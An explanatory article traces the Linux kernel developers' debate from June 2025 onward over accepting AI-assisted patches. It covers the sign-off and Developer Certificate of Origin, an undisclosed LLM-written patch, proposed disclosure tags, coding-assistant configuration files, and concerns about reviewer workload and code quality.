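# The Linux kernel developers' debate over AI-assisted code, and the policy released in April 2026

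## How a patch enters the Linux kernel and who answers for it

The Linux kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, the program that divides a computer's processor, memory and devices among the other programs. Linus Torvalds started it in 1991 as a student in Helsinki. Its open-source licence lets anyone read, copy and change the code, and several thousand developers now work on it, most of them employed by large companies. From June 2025 these developers argued over whether to accept code written with AI tools, who answers for it, and how contributors should disclose where it came from. The debate led to two short documents, which Torvalds merged on 10 February 2026 and were released with Linux 7.0 that April.

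The tools at issue were mostly coding assistants, which are programs that write, change or explain code on request. They are built on large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on text and code. A developer describes a change in ordinary language and gets back edited files, often with a draft of the accompanying explanation. Kernel developers had long used other programs to generate changes. Coccinelle, for instance, applies one rewriting rule across thousands of files. A person writes that rule and a reviewer can read it, whereas an LLM's output comes with no such rule.

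### From an email to a release

A developer who wants to change the Linux kernel, for example to add support for a new power-saving mode to a network driver, emails the proposed source code change, called a patch, for review. *Submitting patches*, part of the kernel's documentation, requires the patch to be plain text in the body of the email so that other developers can quote and comment on individual lines. The developer sends it to the mailing list and the people responsible for that part of the kernel. If the work needs several steps, the developer sends a numbered series of patches, each containing one logical change, preceded by an introductory email called the cover letter.

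Reviewers reply on the list with questions and objections. The developer answers them, revises the code and posts a new version, sometimes several times. A small fix can get through quickly, while a large or controversial change can take years, according to the kernel documentation's *How the development process works*.

Once the objections stop, the patch must be accepted by a maintainer, a developer who decides which patches enter one part of the kernel and passes them on towards Torvalds. For example, the maintainer for network drivers adds a driver patch to a personal copy of the kernel source, called a tree, and the maintainer for all networking then pulls that tree into a larger one. These chains rarely have more than two or three links. Another tree, linux-next, combines the maintainers' trees so that testers can find conflicts between them early.

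The last stop is mainline, Torvalds's own copy of the source, from which every release comes. Mainline is open to new features for only about two weeks in each development cycle. During this period, called the merge window, the top maintainers ask Torvalds to pull the patches they have collected. A feature that misses the window waits for the next cycle. Torvalds then publishes a first test version, and for the next six to ten weeks he takes almost nothing but fixes, publishing a new test version about once a week until he judges the kernel stable enough to release.

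Linux 7.0 followed this calendar. Torvalds released its predecessor, 6.19, on 8 February 2026, as Corbet (2026) reported in *Development statistics for 6.19* on LWN, a news site that covers kernel development. Five days later, Alden (2026) counted 7,695 commits (changes recorded in the project's history) merged for 7.0 in *The first half of the 7.0 merge window*. The two AI documents are text files inside the kernel source, so they went through the same process as code. Torvalds merged them in the first days of the window, and two months of test versions followed before the release, which is why the press dates the policy to April.

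### Where information about a patch can go

A contributor who wants to mention an AI tool has four places to do it.

| Place | Usual content | In the permanent history? |
|---|---|---|
| Cover letter | Purpose and outline of a whole series | No, though the email stays in the public list archive |
| Changelog | What the patch does and why | Yes |
| Tags, at the end of the changelog | Standard lines recording who took part | Yes |
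| Below the "---" line | Notes for reviewers, such as what changed since the last version | No; the software strips them when a maintainer applies the patch |

Git, the version-control program that Torvalds and the maintainers use, permanently stores each change with its changelog. Contributors are supposed to write the changelog for a reader who has long forgotten the discussion on the mailing list. Tags are the part of the changelog that a program can search most easily. "Reviewed-by:" names someone who has examined the patch and considers it worth having, with no known problems serious enough to keep it out. "Tested-by:" and "Reported-by:" credit testers and the people who found bugs. "Co-developed-by:" names a co-author, whose own sign-off must come on the very next line.

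So where a disclosure is placed determines who will see it. A note in the cover letter reaches the reviewers, who may want to read the code with more suspicion, but it isn't kept in the history, whereas a tag is. Someone who learns in 2030 that a particular tool tended to introduce a certain bug could list every patch tagged with the tool's name with one command. Without tags, they would have to search old email. The drawback is a permanent line in the changelog for something that may have mattered only during the review.

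### The sign-off and the lawsuit behind it

One tag is compulsory. With a "Signed-off-by:" line, which gives a name and an email address, a person certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a statement of four short clauses. In plain words they run:

- (a) I wrote this, wholly or partly, and I have the right to submit it under the open-source licence named in the file; or
- (b) it builds on earlier work which, as far as I know, carries a suitable open-source licence, and that licence lets me submit the work with changes under the same terms; or
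- (c) someone who certified one of these things gave it directly to me, and I have not altered it.
- (d) I understand that the contribution is public, and that the project will keep a record of it, including my name and my sign-off, indefinitely.

The first three clauses are alternatives, and the fourth applies to every signer. Only (b) allows for honest ignorance about where earlier work came from. All four concern origin, licence and public record. The signer does not promise that the code works, or that they understand it.

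The sign-off must also come from a known identity, since the kernel doesn't accept anonymous contributions. People who handle the patch on its way to Torvalds add their own sign-offs beneath the author's, in order, so the changelog shows the route the patch took. In 2025, developers disputed whether anyone can truthfully sign clause (a) for code that a model wrote.

The kernel had none of this until 2004. In March 2003 the SCO Group, a company that sold Unix systems, sued IBM, alleging that it had put Unix technology into Linux without the right to do so. SCO also demanded licence fees from companies that merely used Linux. A jury found in 2010 that another company, Novell, owned the Unix copyrights, and the case against IBM was not settled until 2021.

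The developers' immediate problem was proving where their code came from. In *Explicitly documenting patch submission*, a message sent to the kernel mailing list on 23 May 2004, Torvalds (2004) complained that SCO had claimed code he had written more than a decade earlier, and that refuting such claims had meant searching list archives from 1992. For one file, the best evidence of originality was how bad the bugs in its first version had been. He proposed the sign-off so that nobody would have to do this again in ten years, and attached a first version of the certificate with clauses (a) to (c). Version 1.1, which is still in use, added clause (d). On 24 May 2004, OSDL (2004), the industry consortium that then employed Torvalds, presented the certificate to the press as a way of "eliminating doubt surrounding the origin of Linux code".

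Torvalds had a second, non-legal reason for wanting sign-offs. In a reply to the list on 25 May, he wrote that if somebody traced a malfunction to a particular change, he would want the people who approved the change to look at it as well as the person who wrote it, because the approvers usually know why the code went in and which problems they saw or missed. The author might not even be the best person to ask. Torvalds wanted a sign-off even from someone who merely resubmits a forgotten patch unaltered.

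From the start, a sign-off has therefore provided both a legal assurance and a list of people to go to when something breaks. AI raised concerns about both again. Corbet (2025) reported in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* that by August 2025 developers' worries included another lawsuit like SCO's and contributors who could not answer a reviewer's questions about their own patches.

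### Reviewers' time

Someone who knows the relevant part of the kernel has to read each patch, often several times. The documentation warns newcomers that review is tiring and that reviewers get grumpy, and asks them to send no more than 15 patches at once. Most maintainers have day jobs in which other people's patches may not come first. Even small spelling and style fixes from beginners have become unwelcome, because someone has to look at them. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, which came out of the AI debate, says in its opening paragraph that tools can increase the volume of contributions and that the time of reviewers and maintainers is "a scarce resource".

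Figures for three releases illustrate that volume. Those for 6.15 come from LWN, those for 6.19 from Corbet's statistics, and those for 7.3 from Vaughan-Nichols's *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever* (2026).

| Release | Date | Patches merged | Developers | First-time developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.15 | May 2025 | 14,612 | 2,068 | 262 |
| 6.19 | February 2026 | 14,344 | 2,141 | 333 |
| 7.3 | October 2026 | 18,765 | 3,021 | 807 |

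The number of merged patches hardly changed while the developers were arguing about a policy. It then rose by 31 per cent between releases 6.19 and 7.3, and the number of newcomers more than doubled. The merge window for 7.4 was even larger, and Torvalds attributed this mainly to AI tools, according to Rudra (2026) in *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge*.

These counts also understate the work because they cover only accepted patches, while reviewers also read rejected patches and superseded versions. Patches from newcomers probably take the longest to review, since a maintainer who has never dealt with the sender has no record to judge them by. The whole system depends on such records. Torvalds wrote in 2004 that when a trusted colleague sends him a patch, he trusts it because of who sent it, even if he has never heard of the author.

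### Who can decide what

Only Torvalds can merge changes into mainline, and the documentation calls him "the final arbiter of all changes". Of the more than 9,500 patches in an older release, 2.6.38, he chose 112 himself and relied on maintainers to choose the rest. The project's rules are files in the same source tree, so he also has the final say on their wording. But he can't command the reviewers, whose employers pay their salaries, and a maintainer can refuse a patch long before Torvalds sees it.

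The Technical Advisory Board (TAB), which drafted the contributor guidelines, has little formal power. It dates from 2006, when kernel developers wanted a voice inside OSDL. A year later, OSDL became part of the Linux Foundation, the industry-funded body that now supports the kernel. The TAB has ten members who serve two-year terms, and half the seats are up for election each year, according to *2025 LF Technical Advisory Board election* (Linux Foundation Technical Advisory Board, 2025). Its chair sits on the Foundation's own board, and companies ask the TAB when they want the kernel community's view. In *An open seat on the TAB*, Corbet (2025), who was leaving after 18 years as a member, wrote that it has "almost no power at all" and cannot compel anybody to do anything. He also called it a sort of governing board for a community that has none, and gave the policy on machine-generated contributions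 as an example of the difficult issues it handles.

The Maintainers Summit is a yearly invitation-only meeting where leading maintainers settle questions of process. An agreement there matters a good deal because the attendees will later accept or refuse the patches. For it to become a rule, somebody still has to write it up, send the text to the mailing lists as a patch and get Torvalds to merge it.

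### The people and their employers

Torvalds and Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions that follow each release, are both fellows of the Linux Foundation, which pays them to work on the kernel full time. Corbet credits this arrangement with keeping them independent of any one vendor's agenda. Corbet edits LWN, maintains the kernel's documentation, and sat on the TAB until the end of 2025, so much of the best reporting on this debate comes from someone who took part in it.

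Several of the others worked for companies with a stake in AI. The programme entry for the board's public session that December, Williams, Hansen and colleagues (2025), *TAB Q&A*, lists Kees Cook, who works on kernel security, under Google, and Steven Rostedt, who maintains the kernel's tracing tools, without an employer. Dave Hansen and Dan Williams worked at Intel, and Theodore Ts'o worked at Google. Employees of Intel, Google and Nvidia held at least half of the ten seats. Some of the people writing the rules therefore worked for companies that sold AI models or the chips that run them, at a time when, as Corbet noted, companies were pushing their developers to use such tools. These affiliations don't show that anyone argued on an employer's instructions, and board members disagreed among themselves about the tools.

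Lorenzo Stoakes, a memory management maintainer who worked for Oracle, was not on the board and became one of the most persistent critics of its draft. The argument began with a patch by Sasha Levin, the Nvidia employee, who helps Kroah-Hartman with the stable kernels.

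## An undisclosed AI-written patch and the first proposals, June to July 2025

In June 2025 Levin gave a talk about using LLMs in kernel work at the Open Source Summit North America, a Linux Foundation conference. One of his examples was a patch already released in Linux 6.15 under his name. Corbet (2025) reported in *Supporting kernel development with large language models* that an LLM had written all of it, including the changelog. Levin had reviewed and tested the code. Steven Rostedt, the maintainer who had accepted the patch, learned from Corbet's article that an LLM had written it.

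Levin described LLMs as the next generation of compiler. Programmers once wrote the processor's instructions by hand, then moved to higher-level languages despite some sneering, and he expected them to move again. He thought LLMs were good at small, well-defined tasks but could not yet write a new device driver. He also liked them for changelogs, which are often harder to write than the patch, especially for people whose first language isn't English.

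His second example was git-resolve, a script that Torvalds merged for Linux 6.16. Developers refer to earlier changes by a shortened identifier, and as the history grows, a short identifier can match more than one change. The script finds the full identifier, sometimes from an incorrect one. An LLM generated the script, along with documentation and a full set of tests, both unusual for the kernel's helper scripts.

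Much of the talk covered uses of LLMs that add no code to the kernel. Stable kernel maintainers have to read around 100 patches a day to find the five or ten worth copying into older versions. Levin's program for this, AUTOSEL, has several LLMs vote on each patch and passes the likely ones to a human. He used similar software to look for security fixes. When a listener asked whether people would trust such output too much, Levin replied that humans are often wrong too. Another asked about the licence of generated code. Levin hadn't really thought about it and assumed he was free to use it.

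### What the patch changed

The patch changed the kernel's tracing code, which records what a running kernel is doing. Each kind of event has a number, and the code uses a hash table to find the description for that number quickly. The table consists of 128 short lists, and a small calculation on the event's number determines which list to search. The tracing code had its own implementation of the table, which the patch replaced with the kernel's standard one from hashtable.h, a file Levin had written years earlier. The patch added seven lines and removed twelve.

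The old code gave the table's size as the number of lists, 128, while the standard interface takes the number of binary digits needed to choose among them, which is 7 because 2 to the power of 7 is 128. Someone who copied the old figure across would have asked for 2 to the power of 128 lists. The LLM's patch correctly used 7. It also dropped the line that worked out the list number by hand, since the standard interface does that itself. Levin offered both details as evidence that the generated code was correct and efficient.

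The patch also dropped the old table's "__read_mostly" marking, which makes the compiler store a variable alongside others that rarely change, so that processors don't have to reload it whenever a frequently changed variable nearby is updated. An LWN reader noticed the omission on the day the article appeared, and noted that the standard interface has a variant that would have kept the marking. *[PATCH] tracing*, which Levin (2025) had sent to the mailing list in March, confirms the omission. Its changelog explains the new interface and the renamed constant but doesn't mention the marking or AI.

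Nobody showed that the kernel ran slower as a result. Rostedt wrote that the table is used only to output traces, where speed isn't critical, and that the marking could probably be removed, though in a separate patch. Another reader thought that removing it might even be an improvement for a table this large and sparse.

Levin himself had made the same mistake in October 2012, when he posted *[v8,16/16] tracing output* (Levin 2012), a nearly identical conversion of the same table. That patch also changed 128 to 7 and left out the marking, and Rostedt approved it within the hour. It evidently never went in, because the hand-made table was still there in 2025. The mistake is therefore poor evidence that LLMs are more careless than people. The 2012 patch also weakens Levin's example, because it had been in public archives for more than twelve years and the model may have learned from it, although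 nothing shows that it did.

### Why Rostedt objected

Rostedt replied in the comments under Corbet's article that the patch had looked to him like the work of a script, perhaps a new code checker. He had thought of asking Levin about it and now wished he had. He had missed the lost marking because he believed that Levin had written the code and would not have removed a marking without saying so. Levin had, however, done that in 2012. Rostedt said he would have looked harder if he had known that a program generated all of the code.

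Levin answered that he, the author of hashtable.h, had missed it too. He wrote that maybe there should be a tag for tool-generated patches, but asked why they should start now, when developers had been sending patches generated by Coccinelle or the kernel's own style checker for over a decade without one. Rostedt replied that those developers say in the changelog which tool they used, and that he includes the script with his own Coccinelle patches so that others can check whether he got it right. He called the marking a "red herring" and said that the real issue was transparency.

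Some readers of the article took Levin's side. One argued that nobody discloses which editor they used, and that a review should judge whether the patch is correct. Another answered that reviewers have learned over many years to look for the mistakes people make in good faith, but an LLM can produce tidy, well-documented code that calls functions which don't exist, something a human author is unlikely to do. If so, a reviewer who knows that a patch came from an LLM can check it for different faults.

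Another maintainer, Vlastimil Babka, who works on memory management, assumed that newcomers were already sending undisclosed AI patches, but he was "quite shocked" to hear of one from such an experienced contributor. Levin, who wrote hashtable.h, asked whether it was really a concern that its author had used a tool to convert code to it. He had been making such conversions with various tools since 2012. His reply is a fair defence of his competence to check the patch, but it doesn't address Rostedt's complaint that he had decided how closely to read the patch based on a false assumption about who wrote it.

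Rostedt took the matter to the Technical Advisory Board. He later said his position there was that contributors could use AI but had to disclose it, and that maintainers could refuse the result. He began drafting a text for the board to discuss privately before it was posted to the mailing lists, but somebody else posted one first.

### Gilbert's tag and Levin's configuration files

David Alan Gilbert, a developer who didn't know of the board's discussion, sent his proposal on 24 July after a conversation on social media. In *[RFC PATCH] docs*, Gilbert (2025) proposed adding twelve lines to *Submitting patches*. ("RFC", or "request for comments", marks a patch as a basis for discussion.) Contributors would have to add a line such as "Generated-by: Example Tool 2.3" whenever an automated system had generated a substantial part of a patch, whether code or text. The rule would cover Coccinelle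 as well as LLMs. Contributors would also have to include the prompt in the changelog where possible, so that others could learn what works.

Gilbert deliberately took no position on whether using AI was a good idea. When challenged, he gave several reasons for a tag:

- People worried about copyright could find the code concerned.
- If a tool turned out to miss a certain kind of check, developers could trace its other patches.
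- Having to declare a tool might prompt contributors to check its output.
- Some open-source projects ban AI-generated code, and they would need to know before borrowing any from the kernel.
- The makers of good tools would get credit.

A day later, Levin (2025) posted *[RFC 0/2] Add AI coding assistant configuration to Linux kernel*. Many coding assistants look for a file of instructions when they start work on a project, but each expects a different file name. Levin proposed adding the files for seven assistants: Claude, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Codeium, Continue, Windsurf and Aider. All seven were links to a single document, which instructed the assistant to follow the kernel's coding style, development process and licensing rules. It also required the assistant to name itself in a Co-developed-by tag and forbade it to add a Signed-off-by tag, because only a human can make the legal certification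 that tag represents.

To demonstrate, Levin asked Claude to correct "dont" to "don't" in the documentation and commit the change. Claude's patch included the line "Co-developed-by: Claude claude-opus-4-20250514" but no sign-off, which it left for Levin to add. The kernel developer Mario Limonciello asked whether people really used AI this way. He was used to AI making suggestions in an editor, before there was a patch to commit, and didn't see how the tag would be added in that case. Levin replied that anyone who commits by hand should add the tag themselves.

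Kees Cook had Claude read the kernel's documentation, build the kernel, study five years of his changelogs to imitate their style, and write down what it had learned. He compared it to an intern who reads very quickly but forgets things, and he was rarely happy with the changelogs it wrote.

Levin posted a second version on 27 July, two days after the first, as *[PATCH 0/4] Add agent coding assistant configuration to Linux kernel*. He had split the instructions into several files, replaced "AI" with "agents" and dropped the "RFC" label, which meant he was now offering the patches for merging (Levin, 2025).

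### Where to record the tool

Developers answered the two proposals with several other ways to disclose a tool.

| Form of disclosure | Place | In the permanent history? | Tools covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Generated-by:" | Tags | Yes | Any program that generated a substantial part |
| Free-text note | Cover letter | No | AI tools |
| "Co-developed-by:" | Tags | Yes | Coding assistants |
| The same line, moved | Below the "---" line | No | Coding assistants |
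| List of tools and versions | After the sign-off | Yes | Compilers, checkers and coding assistants |
| "Assisted-by:" | Tags | Yes | AI tools |

Konstantin Ryabitsev, who runs the kernel project's servers, proposed the cover-letter note. He told Gilbert that the kernel had always accepted automatically generated material, such as reformatted code and tests, without requiring a label, and that a tool's name is little guide to how someone used it. A sender could explain in the cover letter that a model had written part of the series and that they had then heavily reworked it. He was also open to a standard line there that people could search for in the list archive. Laurent Pinchart, who works on camera and video drivers, pointed out that contributors often produce the patches in one series by different means, so a reviewer may not be able to tell from a note about the whole series which ones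 to be wary of.

Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer, wanted the line moved below the "---", where only reviewers would see it. He told Levin that once a patch is merged, a permanent record that some company's AI wrote it "is just free advertising". Rostedt, who adds "(Google)" to his own sign-off to show who pays him, asked how that differed from the company email addresses in many sign-offs. Kicinski replied that advertising wasn't his main point. He said that the information had no proven use, and that nobody had ever needed to record the exact version of the older checking tools. He added that a link in the changelog to the original email would let anyone find the details later.

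Cook at first agreed with Ryabitsev. He could not see a use for a standardised tag, and noted that the kernel's guidelines for academic researchers already ask for a description of the tools used. He changed his mind when Rostedt pointed out that tags would help to trace a recurring bug to one assistant. Cook had once had to find all the commits by a set of authors for a security audit. He wrote that doing the same for an AI tool by searching the mailing-list archive would be possible but "very annoying".

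Dan Williams doubted that a tag would help much, because the author signs the patch and is responsible for debugging it, whatever tools were used. The model's name is also a weak clue, since two people may get quite different code from the same model if they use different prompts or train it further. He suggested that an AI agent could do the annoying search, and Cook agreed that this was a good point. Williams's objection limits what the tag can prove about the cause of a bug, but Rostedt and Cook mainly wanted a list of patches to examine, and a weak clue is enough for that. By early August, Corbet judged that most people in the discussion favoured recording the tool in the patch itself.

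Levin also suggested listing all the tools after the sign-off, including the compiler, the code checkers and any LLM, each with its version number. Someone investigating a bug might then discover that the author's compiler was too old to give the relevant warning. He told Rostedt that he was "advocating for disclosing more, not less".

The name of the tag was still unsettled. A Co-developed-by tag needs the co-author's sign-off too. Cook had written an example for an LLM, with "not@human.with.legal.standing" as its email address, but disliked it because an LLM cannot agree to the Developer Certificate of Origin. When Levin then used Co-developed-by on a real memory management patch, Andrew Morton, who maintains that part of the kernel, called it "innovative", asked where Claude's sign-off was, and said he would support a new tag. Levin replied that an AI can't legally sign off on code, and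 that using Co-developed-by had not been his idea. Ryabitsev and David Hildenbrand, another memory management developer, both suggested Assisted-by. This tag did not imply that the AI was an author or that a sign-off was missing, and the 2026 policy adopted it.

### How much help counts

Levin doubted that anyone could write a rule for when to use a tag. He gave Gilbert the example of clippy, a checker for the Rust programming language, which prints a warning together with a corrected line of code. He asked whether a developer who copies the line should credit clippy, and what should happen if clippy applies the correction itself. He then described starting a one-line definition and letting GitHub Copilot finish it. Gilbert had tried to separate tools that find a problem from tools that write code, and then to grade them by how much they originate. He admitted that he didn't know where the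 Copilot example belonged.

Rostedt was less troubled by hard cases, since nobody can say exactly how much copied code infringes a copyright either. He already credits the computer scientist Donald Knuth when he takes an algorithm from one of Knuth's books, and thought developers should likewise credit AI whenever they would credit a colleague for the same help. In his view, a developer need not disclose that an editor filled in the standard opening of a loop, but should disclose asking an AI for a sorting routine. An AI needs no mention for pointing out a bug that a human then fixes, but it does if it writes the fix.

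Stoakes began with a stricter rule that required the tag whenever AI involvement changed the code. Rostedt objected that nearly everyone might soon be using AI to complete loops, and that a maintainer who refused AI patches would then be rejecting nearly everyone's work. Stoakes called this "a very good point". If almost every patch had the tag, it would be useless to reviewers. But he didn't like Rostedt's test either, because people would argue about what counts as an algorithm. He preferred a list of exceptions, such as spacing changes and the completion of simple loops, provided the developer had checked the result for invented content. He would still want to look more closely at AI-completed code, since an LLM's errors can be very hard to spot.

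Developers also disagreed about spelling corrections. Mauro Carvalho Chehab, who maintains the kernel's media drivers, said the LLM had not developed anything when it corrected "dont" in Levin's demonstration. He argued that it had done what any spellchecker does, and that the kernel has no tag for spellcheckers.

Measuring the AI's share would not have settled the matter. Cook estimated that an LLM had written about 70 per cent of the characters in two of his test patches, and he then went through them test by test, correcting and adding to them. He put the figure at 100 per cent for a fix to a camera driver, but he had guided the analysis and asked for style changes. In the discussion of Levin's second version, he answered "Maybe, maybe not" to the question of whether AI had written the whole patch.

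This was difficult partly because people wanted the information for different purposes. An autocompleted line matters to someone worried about subtle errors, while someone worried about copyright cares more about the amount of text and the kind of tool. Pinchart noted that the legal position is fairly clear for a program that always turns the same input into the same output, and much less so for an LLM. He didn't think the developers had yet agreed which problem they were trying to solve. Still, Levin's hard cases were all small. An LLM had written his entire patch for 6.15, including the changelog, and Gilbert, Rostedt and Stoakes would each have required him to disclose that.

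### Rules for people before settings for tools

On Monday 28 July Babka told Levin that his patches were "somewhat premature" because the kernel first needed a clear policy on LLMs for humans to follow. Levin's series included a file of legal requirements, but it was part of the instructions for the assistant. If the assistant left out the Co-developed-by tag, the developer had no instruction to check for it. Babka feared that contributors would conclude that the kernel now officially accepted AI-assisted work, and that the configuration files took care of everything.

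Stoakes had evidence that they might not. He had recently asked an LLM about one section of the kernel's list of maintainers. The answer had the section's name and contents wrong, and included an assurance that he could check them. Levin agreed that he wouldn't trust an LLM with anything beyond mechanical changes and writing tests. He said most LLMs skipped the kernel's documentation, and he wanted at least to make them read it first.

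Stoakes also objected, copying in Torvalds, but he was more concerned with how outsiders would understand the change. He said that if the files were merged, the press would report that "Linux kernel welcomes AI patches", whatever Levin intended. He also argued that a step of this size should not go from a quiet request for comments to a finished submission over one weekend. He asked for an official policy document, and for a discussion at the Maintainers Summit before anything else happened.

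Stoakes also disliked adding files for named commercial products, because they might look like endorsements. Kroah-Hartman replied that the kernel already contained a settings file for text editors. Pinchart pointed out that this file isn't tied to any vendor, and Stoakes considered paid subscription services entirely different. Levin said the project could always drop the files for assistants that performed badly. Stoakes thought this would make the problem worse, because keeping a file would then look like approval. In August, the developer Nicolas Frattaroli accused Levin of advertising the customers of his employer, Nvidia.

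Levin replied to both Babka and Stoakes that the kernel already accepted AI-generated patches. Its documentation required a sign-off and didn't mention LLMs, so a newcomer who read it carefully would conclude that they were allowed on the same terms as any other patches. In his view, his series therefore added restrictions where there had been none. This was an accurate reading of the documents, but Stoakes replied that hardly anyone had read them that way, and that people were probably holding back because they didn't know how maintainers would react. He argued that new files with the names of AI products on them would remove that doubt.

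Levin said that he was in no hurry and would wait until after the summit in December. He wanted the text ready because any policy would need something like it to make the tools comply. On 9 August, Levin (2025) posted *[PATCH v2 0/2] Add unified configuration for coding agents*, which moved the guidance into the kernel's general introductory file, with separate directions for developers, researchers, maintainers and AI assistants. The policy for people took longer. Kroah-Hartman had told Stoakes that Rostedt was working on one, but Rostedt explained on 30 July that he had held back when he saw Gilbert's proposal because he didn't want to start a third public discussion while two were under way.

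## Whether to accept such patches at all: quality and reviewers' time, July to December 2025

Babka and Stoakes wanted a policy before any settings for tools, and the first question was whether to accept AI-assisted patches at all. In August 2025 Corbet thought a ban unlikely, but several maintainers gave reasons to reject such patches, or at least not encourage them. Besides copyright, they worried about contributors who can't explain their own code, mistakes that reviewers don't expect, the time review takes, and newcomers who never learn.

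### Code that the sender cannot explain

A maintainer might ask why a function takes a lock at one point and not at another, to find out whether the author had a reason or made a mistake. David Hildenbrand worried that contributors who couldn't answer such questions would paste them into the LLM that had written the patch. He would then be discussing the code with the LLM, while the contributor only relayed messages.

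Al Viro, who maintains the kernel's file system layer, called LLMs "a force multiplier" for the many developers who had for years been sending machine-generated patches they didn't understand. He thought every patch, whatever its origin, must have somebody "able to handle active questioning" about it.

Levin answered that "AI doesn't send patches on its own - humans do". Whoever signs off on an AI-assisted patch is responsible for all of it, as with any other patch. Rostedt suggested writing this into the documentation, so that a sign-off would also mean that the submitter understands the code and can fix problems with it, neither of which the Developer Certificate of Origin covers.

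Levin and Viro agreed that a person has to answer for the patch. That rule doesn't save the maintainer much time, because the maintainer has to read the patch and ask about it before finding out that the sender can't answer. The maintainer can also do little to hold a stranger to the rule, since a stranger can stop replying. Corbet doubted that a new sentence in the documentation would slow down people who had already been sending patches they didn't understand.

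The developers had years of experience with older kinds of machine-generated patches, but Hildenbrand was describing something he expected to happen. Reviewers elsewhere later ran into it. In August 2026, *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (Nelson 2026) listed people "mechanically copy-pasting to and from an LLM" as one of three main problems that LLMs had caused for the developers of the Rust programming language.

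### Mistakes that reviewers don't expect

One reader of the article about Levin's patch had already warned that an LLM's mistakes differ from the human mistakes reviewers have learned to catch. They get through partly because an LLM's patches are tidy. A muddled changelog or odd formatting would put a reviewer on guard, since someone careless about small things may be careless about the code too. Nelson's list included the same problem, that polished work no longer shows that its author made an effort or understood it.

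Viro (2025) gave a more basic reason in *AI review?*, posted on LWN in September. He called the AI of the day "unable to understand, period" and thought it could only produce text that statistically resembles a genuine review of some vaguely similar code. He was discussing AI as a reviewer, but his explanation also applies to patches. He wrote that the difference between broken and correct code can be "subtle and highly non-local". For example, a line may be correct only if a function in another file has already taken a lock, and nothing near the line shows this.

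A reader called mb replied by describing a bug in his own networking program that very occasionally made connections hang. He had spent two weeks looking for the cause, which was hard to locate because other parts of the system restarted and retried. He gave Google's Gemini the source code and his findings so far. The first sentence of its answer identified a copy-and-paste mistake in line 530, where the program copied the wrong handle for stopping a task. The old task therefore kept running, and other tasks kept communicating with it. Gemini also correctly explained how this caused the hangs.

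Another reader, iabervon, suggested that this had worked because an LLM is good at spotting the most unlikely text in a program. That text is often the bug when an author has been overlooking it, because the author keeps reading the line as what it ought to be. This ability is less useful when a patch is correct, or when its fault lies in an idea that looks normal. The case still counts against Viro's flat verdict, since the effects of this bug were far from its cause. But mb also said that AI usually failed to help him, and that he considered it worth using if it helped once in twenty attempts.

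In 2025 nobody had measured how often LLM-written kernel patches were wrong, and nobody could have found all such patches, because contributors didn't have to disclose them. The developers had only individual examples, such as the marking lost from Levin's patch and the wrong answer Stoakes got about the list of maintainers.

OX Security, a software security company, compared AI-assisted and human-written code in more than 300 repositories outside the kernel, 50 of which used tools such as Copilot, Cursor or Claude. According to Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*, OX found that the models' code was no worse line for line than people's, and that the problem was its volume. This is some evidence that LLMs don't make more mistakes per line, but it doesn't show whether reviewers catch those mistakes as easily. Ordinary repositories may also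 be a poor guide to the kernel, where many processors change the same data at once.

The tools were also improving during the debate. In LWN's *Quotes of the week* (2025), Cook recalled that code from older LLMs had looked like "garish copy/pastes from Stack Overflow", a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Newer ones seemed to him to generalise from the code they had read. Viro had limited his verdict to AI's "present state", which then changed. Alex Bennée works on QEMU, a program that imitates a whole computer so that another operating system can run inside it. In *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* (2026), he wrote that LLMs had become much better at diagnosing security bugs around March 2026. He added that worthless reports had become harder to recognise as the tools improved.

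### Seconds to write, hours to review

Writing a patch by hand takes time, which used to limit how many a careless contributor could send. An LLM removes most of that limit, but reviewing a patch takes as long as before. If generating a patch takes five minutes and reviewing it takes an hour, one person could generate enough patches in under three and a half hours to fill a reviewer's 40-hour week.

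Hildenbrand wrote that "we cannot keep complaining about maintainer overload" while encouraging people to send even more patches. A reader of Corbet's August article agreed that the kernel already had enough patches to review. He expected many people to use the new tools without understanding the tools' limitations or their own, and to leave overloaded maintainers to decide what to do with the results.

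Corbet thought that low-quality patches might increase tenfold, based on what had happened in other areas, and Kroah-Hartman said that the increase had already begun. But Corbet also noted that there had not yet been a flood of LLM-written memory management patches. The number of merged patches stayed about level until early 2026. That number excludes rejected patches, so it doesn't disprove Kroah-Hartman's observation, but no one in the discussion gave a count of rejected patches. The imbalance between writing and reviewing kernel patches was clear in 2025, but how many more low-quality patches it would lead to was still a forecast.

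LLMs might also save reviewers some work. A reader called wtarreau said that a well-trained LLM can catch the mistakes reviewers usually point out in the first round, so that the author can fix them before sending the patch. Corbet mentioned using LLMs to write tests and find patterns that people have difficulty seeing. These savings depend on the sender using the tool carefully, and wtarreau also expected more "clueless people" to sign off on patches they didn't understand. He wanted contributors to disclose AI help partly so that maintainers could ignore those who send only low-quality patches, or at least avoid explaining every fault to someone who won't understand.

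Rostedt wanted a clear policy that maintainers may decline AI-generated code. Maintainers normally reject patches for technical reasons, but he argued that AI raises questions they can't answer, such as whether the code is legal and whether anyone can trust it. The policy would give them "something to point to" when a contributor insisted.

Bennée's account of QEMU's bug reports illustrates the imbalance. One person filed 120 seemingly valid reports within a few minutes. Another report, about migration (moving a running virtual machine from one computer to another), ran to nearly 4,000 words and included a purpose-built test program. After a long read, Bennée worked out that the receiving end shuts down if somebody deliberately feeds it corrupted data. He still couldn't tell whether this mattered, and thought a migration expert would probably have to look. These bug reports were from 2026,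 but maintainers have to read long AI-written patch descriptions in the same way.

### What a newcomer learns

Explaining to a newcomer why a patch is wrong may save maintainers time later, because the newcomer avoids the mistake in the next patch and some newcomers eventually become reviewers. Another LWN reader, khim, argued that this benefit disappears with an LLM, which, unlike a coworker, does not learn from an objection and will make the same mistake for the next contributor. Changing that would mean training a new version of the model, which khim thought contributors would not be able to afford any time soon. For that reason, khim thought contributors should have to correct the LLM's recurring faults themselves instead of leaving them to maintainers.

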